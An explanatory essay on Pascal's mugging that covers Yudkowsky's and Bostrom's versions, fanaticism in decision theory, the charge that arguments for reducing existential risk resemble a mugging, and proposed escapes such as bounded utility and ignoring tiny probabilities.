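# Pascal's mugging, existential risk, and why tiny probabilities of vast stakes fail to persuade

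## What is Pascal's mugging?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet. He promises you an enormous reward tomorrow if you hand it over, or threatens an enormous harm if you don't. You are almost certain he is lying, but you can't set the probability that he is telling the truth at exactly zero, and he can name any reward he likes. If you always choose by multiplying the stakes by their probability, he can name a reward large enough to oblige you to pay, which seems absurd.

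Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, coined the name in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*, brought the problem into academic philosophy. Critics have since compared arguments for reducing existential risk to Pascal's mugging. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

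### Credence, utility and expected value

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, given what they know. After reading the forecast, for example, your credence that it will rain today might be 0.7. In discussions of AI, p(doom) is an informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, though definitions and time spans vary. Utility is a number that represents how much someone values an outcome.

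Expected value is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In a coin bet from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, you pay $1 to play, and you win $3 on heads and nothing on tails, so you finish either $2 up or $1 down. With a fair coin, the expected value of playing is (½ × $2) + (½ × −$1) = $0.50. Not playing is worth zero, so you should play. If the prize drops to $2, the expected value of playing is also zero, and you may as well not play. The $0.50 from the first bet is roughly your average gain per toss if you play many times, whereas the mugger makes his offer once.

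The same arithmetic applies to lives. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Kosonen compares a charity that saves one person for certain with one that has a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. The second will probably save nobody, but it saves 10 lives in expectation (0.01 × 1,000), compared with one for the first. A 0.1 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people also saves 10 in expectation, as does a one in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷. Anyone who ranks actions by expected value must therefore prefer even that last gamble to saving one person for certain.

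Some writers describe the mugging in terms of expected utility instead of expected value. Wilkinson (2022) explains in *In defence of fanaticism* that the two can differ because utility may be any increasing function of value. The second million lives could therefore add less utility than the first million, or hardly any. The mugging works most straightforwardly on someone whose utility rises in proportion to value, without limit.

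### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that you should bet on God even if you doubt that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument from three premises. If God exists, wagering for God brings infinite utility, while every other outcome has some finite value. Rationality requires you to give God's existence a probability above zero. And rationality requires you to maximise expected utility. Write p for your probability that God exists and f for what you get if you wager for a God who doesn't. The expected utility of wagering for God is then

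(∞ × p) + f × (1 − p) = ∞

and it stays infinite whether p is a half or one in a trillion. Wagering against God has a finite expected utility, so you should wager for God.

The argument depends on the infinite reward, which critics consider its weakest part. Some doubt that infinite utility makes sense. Others point out that one could bet on other gods. Diderot observed in 1746 that an imam could reason this way just as well, and Yudkowsky adds a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. If each god offers an infinite reward, betting on any of them has the same expected utility.

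The philosophers Antony Duff and Alan Hájek found an odder defect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering outright. Even if you ignore the question and go for a hamburger, there is some small chance that you will end up wagering for God, and that chance multiplied by infinity is also infinity. Every action therefore ties for best, and the rule to maximise expected utility no longer favours any of them. Defenders have replies, such as breaking the tie in favour of the more probable god, but this adds a principle to Pascal's argument.

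Pascal's mugging is Pascal's wager with a very large but finite prize, so these escapes don't work. Halving the chance of a finite reward halves its expected value, so someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to accept does worse than someone who simply accepts. Two rival prizes tie only if their sizes and probabilities happen to balance. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* leaves out infinities for this reason, as Bostrom had done before.

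### Five dollars against 3^^^^3 lives

In Yudkowsky's version the stranger asks for five dollars. If you refuse, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. (The Matrix here is our own world, on the supposition that it is itself a simulation and that he is in touch with somebody outside it.)

The carets are a typed form of the up-arrow notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation:

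3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

Two arrows repeat the exponentiation:

3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

Adding one arrow to 3^3 raises its value from 27 to about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow step, so 3^^^3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of only four threes already equals a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. The number in the stranger's threat, 3^^^^3, has one more arrow than 3^^^3.

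Yudkowsky points out that, on a standard way of assigning probabilities, the threat doesn't become less believable as fast as it becomes more terrible. This method, Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. You measure a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and before you look at any evidence, you halve its probability for each extra binary digit of program. The program's running time and memory use don't affect the probability.

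Very short programs can describe very large numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra arrow adds ten binary digits to the program, which divides the probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Going from one arrow to two multiplies the stake by about 282 billion, so probability times stake rises by a factor of about 276 million. A third arrow divides the probability by another 1,024 but raises the stake to the tower of exponents.

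The stranger's claim to magic powers lowers the probability of his story far more than the arrows in 3^^^^3 do. Describing a simulated world whose outside operator takes instructions from him requires a long program, and Yudkowsky accepts that such a world is much less probable than a few English words would suggest. But this penalty doesn't grow with the number the stranger names. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

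One reader objected in the comments that refusing might just as easily save the people as kill them, so the two possibilities cancel. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. For someone who maximises expected value, the cancellation would have to be exact, because any remaining difference in probability, multiplied by 3^^^^3, outweighs everything else in the calculation, including the fate of the Earth.

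Yudkowsky raised the puzzle because of what it might mean for AI. A person would dismiss the mugger, but an AI that computes probabilities by this method and acts on the result would have no way to do so unless its designers had built one in. A philosopher could then take control of its decisions as a joke. Yudkowsky wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than hand over the money, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution and asked his readers for ideas.

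### Bostrom's dialogue

Bostrom drops the arrows and the simulated victims, and his mugger offers a benefit, whereas Yudkowsky's stranger threatened a harm. A mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Pascal himself in a dark alley and offers to pay him the next day for his wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal.

| The mugger promises | Pascal's credence that he will get it | Expected return | Pascal's response |
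|---|---|---|---|
| 100 livres | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 livre | Refuses |
| 20,000 livres | much lower | no figure given | Refuses |
| 10 quadrillion happy days | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 happy day | Would break even |
| 1,000 quadrillion happy days | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 100 happy days | Hands over the wallet |

Pascal refuses the mugger's offer to bring him 20,000 livres tomorrow in exchange for the 10 in his wallet. He has just said that the mugger has perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance of keeping a smaller promise. At those odds, the new offer would be worth 20 livres, twice what is in the wallet. But Pascal doubts that the mugger even has 20,000 livres, so he gives the larger promise a lower probability. If that probability is below 1 in 2,000, the deal is a bad one. With ordinary promises, the chance that someone can deliver falls as he offers more, and this can offset the larger reward.

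So the mugger changes his offer. He says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and has magical powers that can give Pascal any finite amount of utility, so his resources no longer limit what he can offer. When the mugger questions him, Pascal confirms that he maximises expected utility and counts it in happy days, that 2,000 such days are twice as good to him as 1,000, and that his utility has no upper limit. He has no aversion to risk, and a happy day counts the same for him however far off it is.

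Pascal then estimates two probabilities. He thinks the chance that the mugger has these powers is about one in a quadrillion (a quadrillion is a 1 followed by 15 zeros). He also thinks that somebody who really was an Operator of the Seventh Dimension might well be honest about the rest, so he puts the chance that the mugger has the powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion.

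At one chance in 10 quadrillion, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days has an expected value of one happy day, which is what the wallet is worth to Pascal. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. That raises the expected value to 100, leaving Pascal 99 ahead after subtracting the one he gives up. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics. His last objection is that he has begun to have doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that his powers are strictly finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

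The order of the questions matters because Pascal commits to a credence for any promise at all before he hears what the mugger will promise. He therefore can't lower it when he hears the number, as he did with the 20,000 livres. Kaczmarek notices this feature of the dialogue and leaves it out of a modern retelling, in which a shifty man wants your pocket change and promises in return to cast a spell that will prevent a quadrillion deaths in an alternate dimension. Without Pascal's earlier commitment, the mugger's argument needs a further premise about how credence changes as the promise grows.

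### The premises, and fanaticism

Both versions rest on the same argument:

1. You ought to choose the action with the highest expected value.
2. Value has no ceiling. For any good outcome there is another that is as many times better as you like.
3. Your credence that the stranger will do as he says is above zero, and it doesn't shrink in proportion as he promises more.

Therefore there is some promise for which you ought to hand over your wallet.

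Let c be what the wallet is worth to you, V the value he promises and p(V) your credence that he will deliver it. You ought to hand over the wallet whenever p(V) × V is greater than c. The third premise guarantees that this happens once V is large enough. If p(V) fell at least as fast as V rose, the product might stay below c however large V became.

Hardly anyone offers this argument as a reason to pay. Kaczmarek reads Bostrom's dialogue as a *reductio ad absurdum* of standard expected value theory, meaning an argument that refutes a position by drawing an absurd conclusion from it. But the conclusion counts equally against the other two premises, and philosophers who refuse to pay disagree about which to give up. Some ignore very small probabilities, some put an upper limit on value, and some deny that the credence would stay high enough to justify paying.

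The general view behind the mugging is called fanaticism, which holds that any modest good you are certain to get is worse than some tiny probability of a large enough good. In Wilkinson's exact statement, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that getting V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting v for certain. The order matters here too, because the fanatic picks the prize after the odds and the certain good are fixed. If value has no ceiling, fanaticism follows from maximising expected value, because any V greater than v/ε is large enough. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving more than a billion lives is better than saving one life for certain.

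The same problem can arise without a mugger. In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 can give it to a charity that distributes bednets against malaria, which is sure to prevent one death, or to speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives, and Wilkinson adds that a large enough finite number would also raise the problem. Expected value would favour the research even if its probability of success were one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the bednets were certain to save a billion people. Suspicion of the mugger may partly explain why the mugging seems ridiculous, but many people also find the positronium gamble hard to accept, even though nobody in it is trying to cheat the donor.

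Not every long shot feels like a mugging. Kaczmarek compares the spell-caster with a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children. In exchange for your pocket change, the warlord will release the medicine if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek would accept the warlord's offer but refuse the spell-caster's, even if the two had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but it wouldn't change anyone's understanding of how the world works.

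A mugging needs a very small probability as well as a very large stake, but the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, an overview on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, warns that people sometimes apply the term to high stakes regardless of their probability. Many donors would happily take Kosonen's 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. One chance in 10²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people has the same expected value, but many would call it a mugging. The definitions don't specify how small the probability must be for a gamble to count as a mugging.

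## Why are arguments for reducing existential risk compared to a mugging?

In 2013, four years after his dialogue about the mugger, Bostrom published a calculation in which a tiny reduction in existential risk outweighs saving a billion people for certain. The calculation, in his *Global Policy* article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, multiplies a tiny probability by a vast good, as the mugger's offer does. Critics who compare work on existential risk to a mugging often quote it.

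### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom assumes that people's lives usually have positive value and that this value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life counts the same whenever it takes place, even if the person doesn't exist yet. Most of what an existential catastrophe would destroy therefore lies in the future. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the second would also prevent the rest of human history.

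Bostrom gives three lower-bound estimates of how many lives that history could contain. The table converts them at 100 years per life. Its last column multiplies each by 10⁻²⁰, the reduction in risk from Bostrom's best-known sentence.

| Who could live | Future lives | Expected lives from cutting the risk by 10⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people at a time on Earth, for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 0.0001 |
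| Biological humans on planets across the reachable universe | 10³² | 10¹² |
| Minds running on computers across the reachable universe | 10⁵² | 10³² |

The best-known sentence uses the largest estimate. Bostrom gives it only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, then supposes that somebody reduces existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. A billionth is 10⁻⁹ and a percentage point is 10⁻², so the reduction is 10⁻²⁰. The expected value is

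10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom writes that the reduction in existential risk is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10²⁰ lives. This published total is too small by a factor of ten billion.

Readers of the EA Forum noticed the discrepancy in a thread called *Help me understand this expected value calculation*. One wondered whether Bostrom meant the old British billion, which is a million million. That would change the two figures to 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, which still don't match.

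Nothing in the paper explains the difference. Neither the text nor the notes apply a further discount, and the 10⁵² follows from Bostrom's stated assumptions. He supposes that a star can power 10⁴² computer operations a second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷, so one star could run 10²⁵ minds at once. Over a star's average life of 5 billion years, that makes 5 × 10³⁴ years of experience, so about 2 × 10¹⁹ stars would supply the 10⁵⁴ years (10⁵² lives) he claims. His estimate for biological humans implies a similar number of stars. Bostrom's 2012 manuscript has the same sentence, so the journal's editors didn't introduce the mistake.

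He most likely miscounted the powers of ten in the last step. Shortly before that, he makes another mistake by equating 10⁵⁴ years of experience with 10⁷¹ operations. You get 10⁷¹ if you multiply years by operations per second and forget that a year has about 30 million seconds.

Correcting the error strengthens Bostrom's point. His more cautious calculation is correct. If we count only the 10¹⁶ lives on Earth, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) saves an expected 10⁸, or 100 million, lives.

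Bostrom hedges when he writes that "one might consequently argue" that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives. In a note, he warns of unresolved problems with extremely small chances and cites his own dialogue about the mugger. In practice, he recommends maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, but calls this a rule of thumb at best.

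Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, concludes that if you take the calculation at face value, you should pass up enormous good in the present even if the chance of success is around 10⁻³⁰, which in practice means however small it is. (At 10⁻³⁰ the expected value is still 10²⁰ lives, the total that Bostrom printed.) Tarsney objects to a theory that makes such a gamble compulsory, though he doesn't think it would be irrational to take it.

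### A mugger who needs no magic

Bostrom's mugger had to claim powers from the Seventh Dimension. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the philosopher Dylan Balfour replaces him with a man in a pub who has printed out some research. The man asks a descendant of Pascal, who maximises expected utility like his ancestor, to buy him a pint. This Pascal reads excerpts from Bostrom's 2013 paper and from work by the philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead, checks them online, and accepts that ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) people could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable.

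The mugger then says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He says the brewery that makes the pub's ale also develops vaccines, and is the only laboratory close to having a vaccine for this plague. But the brewery is £2 short on its electricity bill, no other pub stocks its beer, and the mugger has left his wallet at home.

Pascal puts the probability of the plague at one in a billion. If the plague is real, he gives the rest of the story one chance in a million. Together that makes one in a quadrillion, and

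10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10 expected lives

for the price of a pint. Pascal objects that humanity would probably go extinct from some other cause long before the billion years are up. He puts the chance of this at 99 per cent, which cuts the value of the pint to a tenth of a life. The mugger reckons 20,000 days to a life and says that the pint is still worth 200 days. (A tenth of 20,000 is 2,000, so he undersells it.) Pascal buys the drink.

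The objection about later extinction is a good one. Newberry points out in *How many lives does the future hold* that Bostrom's figures count the people who could exist, not the number we should expect to exist. Bostrom's calculation partly allows for this because it concerns existential risk as a whole, whereas stopping a single plague secures the future only until the next catastrophe.

Balfour calls this mugging "more insidious" than Bostrom's because it relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences about how everyday actions might affect it. Pascal can't accuse the mugger of making up the figure of ten quadrillion lives, which comes from published research. The plague and the underfunded laboratory are far-fetched, but believing in them wouldn't require Pascal to change his view of how the universe works.

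The published figure gives Pascal a defence his ancestor lacked, because the mugger can't raise it at will. At the $2,000 per life in Wilkinson's bednet example, £2 buys a little over a thousandth of a life. If Pascal had thought the story a hundred times less likely, the pint would have been worth exactly a thousandth of a life, so he would have done better to give the money to the bednet charity. A credence of one in a million seems high for a story about a brewery's electricity bill, told by someone who wants a drink. But if the mugger had cited the 10⁵² estimate instead, Pascal would have needed a credence about 10³⁶ times lower still.

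In the second half of the dialogue, the mugger warns Pascal that the future of humanity will go on mugging him for the rest of his life, because every action has some chance of affecting whether humanity survives. If he drives to one grocery shop, he might pass a diplomatic building and crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the same shop's calming blue branding might make some future leader less rash than the other shop's orange would. He hopes, as one of Yudkowsky's readers did, that such possibilities cancel out, but the mugger replies that they are unlikely to cancel exactly. Pascal might even have to commit murder if the expected value favored it.

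### The charge reaches the public

Some donors were already making the argument in earnest. Holden Karnofsky (2016), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recalls talking with supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI research group Yudkowsky co-founded. Most of them argued mainly that MIRI's goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. Karnofsky had rejected this reasoning in 2012, and for some time he thought his main disagreement with them was over how to handle Pascal's mugging.

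In 2015 the dispute reached general magazines and news sites. Evans (2015), in *The Great AI Swindle*, called worry about superintelligent machines "the smart person's Kool Aid" and said many other risks were more pressing and more probable. Someone who ranks risks by multiplying probabilities by stakes could agree that those risks are more probable and still put AI first.

The journalist Dylan Matthews objected to the multiplication itself. That August he wrote an article for Vox about a weekend he had spent at Google among people who wanted their charity to do the most good. When he questioned their focus on AI, they commonly replied that even a very small chance of reducing the risk mattered more than global poverty, because 10⁵² future people might depend on it. Matthews answered that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything", in a passage reproduced in the blog post *My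 expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021).

Matthews also doubted that anyone understands the risks well enough to tell how much a donation to an AI charity would reduce them. If it cuts the odds of doom by 10⁻¹⁷, it saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation. If it cuts them by 10⁻⁶⁵, the expected benefit is a tenth of a trillionth of one life. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes this complaint in his reply, *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015).

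This complaint is about whether anyone knows the probability, but a mugging works even when you have settled on a probability. Even if you can't tell which figure is right and give each an even chance, the average reduction is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the donation still saves 5 × 10³⁴ lives in expectation. To avoid this conclusion, you would have to be almost certain that the smaller figure is correct, which is hard to justify when you know so little about the risk. Alexander agreed with Matthews that the argument from tiny probabilities was philosophically shaky.

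Matthews's article soon drew thousands of shares on social media, according to *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, a post on the EA Forum. The post said that MIRI had "thoroughly disendorsed" the argument years before. MIRI may well have done so, but that doesn't contradict Matthews, who was reporting what people at the conference told him. Karnofsky had heard much the same from MIRI's supporters.

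The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (November 2015), a long profile of Bostrom, mentioned his dialogue about Pascal and the mugger and repeated his 2013 calculation, including its mistaken total. The Future of Life Institute's *From the New Yorker Will Artificial Intelligence Bring Us Utopia or Dystopia* quotes a passage that describes the consequences of extinction, in Bostrom's view, as "near-infinitely bad" however improbable extinction may be. Bostrom's figures are finite, so this wording makes his argument sound more like Pascal's wager than it is. It also suggests that he didn't need extinction to be at all likely, although the first page of his 2013 paper reports typical estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for existential risk this century.

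### The objection in premises

The chance of making the difference is the probability that a given action turns a catastrophe into survival. With that term, the objection can be set out as follows:

1. The case for giving priority to existential risk multiplies astronomical stakes by a tiny chance of making the difference.
2. The mugger's case for handing over your wallet multiplies a vast reward by a tiny probability in the same way.
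3. You shouldn't hand over your wallet.
4. So a large product of this kind isn't enough to justify an action.
5. The case for giving priority to existential risk has nothing else to support it.

Therefore that case fails.

The conclusion is about one argument, so someone could accept all five premises and still want to prevent a plague for the sake of people alive today, provided that this reason didn't depend on astronomical stakes.

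Critics who compare these arguments to a mugging also accept that the expected value is enormous, which other critics deny. In his blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that people have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. He begins with Bostrom's cautious calculation, the one limited to Earth. If the value is inflated enough, a tiny reduction in risk has lower expected value than ordinary charity, and critics can reject the case for reducing it without comparing it to a mugging.

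People who compare these arguments to a mugging may have either of two complaints in mind. One is that the reasoning proves too much. Matthews made this complaint when he said that such reasoning could defend just about anything, and Balfour's grocery shops illustrate the problem. Nobody lies to Pascal about the shops, so becoming more suspicious of strangers won't help him. He has to change how he weighs probabilities or values, or accept that a remote chance of extinction should decide where he buys food.

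But Matthews overstates this complaint. Expected value favours an action only if it does better than the alternatives, and Balfour's Pascal considers only buying the pint or not buying it. If he wants to prevent a plague, he could give the £2 to a laboratory he has reason to believe exists. Someone who cares above all about existential risk would therefore turn down most muggers, because there are more promising ways to reduce it. They would still have to neglect everyone alive today whenever one of those ways offered a slightly better long shot, which Tarsney finds hard to accept.

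The other complaint is that anyone can exploit the reasoning by raising the stakes. Suppose a donor accepts Matthews's lower figure, that a gift would reduce the risk by only 10⁻⁶⁵. A fundraiser could reply with an estimate cited in the notes of Bostrom's paper, that a civilisation which waited for the universe to cool could perform up to 10¹²¹ computations. If each counts as one operation of a simulated brain, that is enough for about 10⁹⁴ lives, and the gift is again worth about 10²⁹ lives in expectation. The donor can doubt the new estimate, but would need a credence below about 10⁻²⁹ to bring the expected value under one life.

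Distrust is reasonable here because the person who stands to gain is choosing the numbers. It's a better reply to a fundraiser than to Bostrom, who derived his figures from stated assumptions about stars and computers that anyone can check, unlike the mugger's claims about the Seventh Dimension. But Bostrom's honesty doesn't make his estimates safe to act on, and the complaint that the reasoning proves too much applies to his argument as well.

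Defenders of work on existential risk most often reject the first premise. They say that the risk from AI is far from tiny, or that a small chance of making the difference is normal for one person in a large joint effort, as it is for a voter. Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism challenges the third premise, since anyone who accepts fanaticism can't refuse the mugger merely because his story is improbable.

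One could also accept the first four premises but reject the fifth by arguing that evidence can distinguish a long shot from a mugging. Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from the record of past impacts, which makes it more like Kaczmarek's snow in Los Angeles than his spell-caster. Bostrom concedes that much of the existential risk in this century may come from speculative scenarios to which no rigorous method can assign precise probabilities. For those scenarios, a defender would have to explain why the available evidence deserves more trust than the mugger's word.

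## Can a rational person ignore very small probabilities?

You can refuse the mugger without disputing his odds if you limit how much value any outcome can have or treat very small probabilities as zero. Both approaches change the rule for making a choice from odds and values.

One reason to change the rule is that following it can almost guarantee disaster. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) imagines Satan offering Pascal a coin toss. Heads brings humanity bliss until the end of the universe, while tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of excruciating pain, after which Satan returns with the same offer. He has time for about 20 million offers before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. The coin is so biased that the chance of even one head in all those tosses is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), but Pascal accepts every time because a head would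 also bring a thousand googolplex happy planets.

Defenders of expected value often reply that gains and losses average out over many bets. Pascal has a billion years of bets ahead of him, but that is far too little time for his gains and losses to average out.

### Value that levels off

Suppose that extra happy days add less and less utility for Bostrom's Pascal, according to this formula:

utility of n happy days = n / (1 + n/1,000,000)

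The first happy day is worth almost exactly 1, as before. A million happy days are worth 500,000, and no number of days is worth as much as 1,000,000. Pascal gives the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping his promise, so even the best possible promise is worth less than

10⁻¹⁶ × 1,000,000 = 10⁻¹⁰

or a ten-billionth of a happy day. His wallet is worth a whole one, so he keeps it. The mugger gains almost nothing by raising his offer from 1,000 quadrillion happy days to 3^^^^3. The ceiling has to be low enough, though. If it stood above 10 quadrillion, some promise would again be worth more than the wallet.

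*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes two ways to justify a ceiling on utility. One is that value itself levels off, so that a life already billions of years long gains little from more years. The other is that value keeps rising but utility levels off, because you are extremely averse to risk. Ceilings are orthodox in decision theory, since, as Kosonen points out, the standard axioms for maximising expected utility require one.

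Risk aversion may not be enough to resist the mugger if there is no upper limit on value. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious person shrinks the probabilities of good outcomes before multiplying them by value. If Pascal squared them, for example, his one chance in 10¹⁶ would become one in 10³², and the mugger could compensate by promising more than 10³² happy days.

A ceiling that stops the mugger also affects choices that don't involve tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life would bring you very close to the ceiling. You are offered two bets on a fair coin. The first gives you 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. With the ceiling in place, the extra years can be worth less than avoiding the extra second of misery, in which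 case you should take the first bet.

Yudkowsky's stranger threatened a harm, so refusing him requires a lower limit on value as well as an upper one. Kosonen describes a choice between two options whose results depend on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the first option creates a huge number of unhappy lives and the second creates far more. If it lands tails, the first gives one person a lollipop and the second gives lollipops to two people. Near the lower limit, the additional unhappy lives hardly count, so on this view the chance of a second lollipop can make the second option better.

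If the ceiling applies to the total value of the world, the value of what you do here depends on what has happened elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas object that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would still matter, however many great things happened in remote galaxies long ago. A ceiling can also favour acts that are very unlikely to help anyone. In their example, the citizens of a utopia have good evidence that the past was also wonderful, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling and further benefits add very little value. An act that helps a few people if the conspiracy theory is true may therefore be better than one that helps everyone if it is false.

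For existential risk, much depends on how high the ceiling is. Suppose it equals the value of a trillion good lives. Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk is then worth at most a hundred-millionth of a life, however many minds the universe could hold, so the argument for such minute reductions fails. Cutting the risk by one in a million could still be worth up to a million lives, which leaves a strong case for larger reductions.

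### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities, however large the prize, in the early eighteenth century in response to a puzzle now called the St Petersburg game. You toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and you win $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, then ¼ × $4, then ⅛ × $8), so the total is infinite. Yet Bernoulli observed that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play.

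Later writers proposed thresholds below which a probability can be ignored. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chances of dying within 24 hours, which he thought worried nobody. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends treating very small probabilities as zero regardless of the utilities at stake. Kosonen reports that Monton's threshold is 1 in 2 quadrillion, though Monton lets people set their own within reason.

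Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion, a fifth of Monton's threshold, so he should treat the probability as zero. Zero multiplied by any number of happy days is zero. But he thought the chance that the mugger had magical powers was one in a quadrillion, which is twice the threshold. If he had also been sure that anyone with such powers would keep his word, the discount wouldn't have applied and he would have lost his wallet.

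As Wilkinson presents it, Monton's argument is that because you live only once, you will never face enough gambles like the mugger's for the wins to make up for the losses. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when you are choosing for yourself, but says that what matters morally is how the whole world goes, which depends on countless people's decisions. Yet at one chance in 10 quadrillion, eight billion people would each have to take 1.25 million such gambles before they could expect a single success. Wilkinson then falls back on the claim that the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* also argues from long series of decisions, and concludes that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always maximising expected value. This argument is more persuasive for ordinary risks, which can average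 out over a lifetime of choices, than for the mugger's.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a weaker rule that lets you ignore very small probabilities but doesn't require it. He argues that nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so a rule that lets you ignore outcomes with zero probability must allow a margin of error. Wilkinson replies that this margin would need its own margin of error, so if you may ignore anything below some small probability ε, you may also ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything.

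Smith's rule may not apply to the mugger. On the reading that Wilkinson thinks Smith prefers, if a gamble has finitely many outcomes, the threshold is set below the probability of the least likely one, so none are ignored. The rule still handles the St Petersburg game, which has infinitely many outcomes. But the mugger's offer has only two, since he either pays or doesn't, so the rule wouldn't let us ignore the small chance that he pays.

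Any fixed threshold also looks arbitrary. Beckstead and Thomas consider one at 0.00001. If value has no ceiling, a gamble with a probability of 0.000011 can still be better than any certain good, and preferring that gamble seems hardly less objectionable than preferring one at 0.00001. At the threshold, a tiny difference in probability outweighs any difference in value, so a chance of creating one life can be better than an almost equal chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives. Some defenders suggest a vague threshold, which makes the cutoff less abrupt but doesn't address the long shots above it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that someone who excludes unlikely possibilities will see no difference between a small risk and a much smaller one, and won't bet on an excluded possibility at any odds.

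### A century cut into minutes

Suppose that a catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of happening this century, and that the risk is the same at every moment.

| Period | Chance of the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A century | 1 in 100 |
| A year | about 1 in 10,000 |
| A day | about 1 in 3.6 million |
| A minute | about 1 in 5 billion |
| A ten-thousandth of a second | about 1 in 3 quadrillion |

If a risk is spread over a century, Buffon's rule would let you ignore it each day, and so for the whole century, even though the total danger is the same however you divide the time. Monton's lower threshold has the same problem if you divide the century more finely.

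Describing outcomes in more detail can also make their probabilities tiny. Beckstead and Thomas imagine an even chance of ten happy years. Each specific way those years could go has a minute probability, so if you ignore all minute probabilities, you will be indifferent to an excellent offer.

Defenders answer that you should group outcomes by how good they are before comparing them with the threshold. Kosonen suggests counting two outcomes as the same if they have the same utility. Beckstead and Thomas formulate a more careful version, tail discounting, though they don't endorse it. You rank an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extremes at either end, up to the threshold probability, except to break ties. The catastrophes in the table are all at the bad end, and their combined probability is 1 in 100, which neither Buffon nor Monton would ignore. The mugger's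 reward is alone at the good end, with a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, so you can still refuse him.

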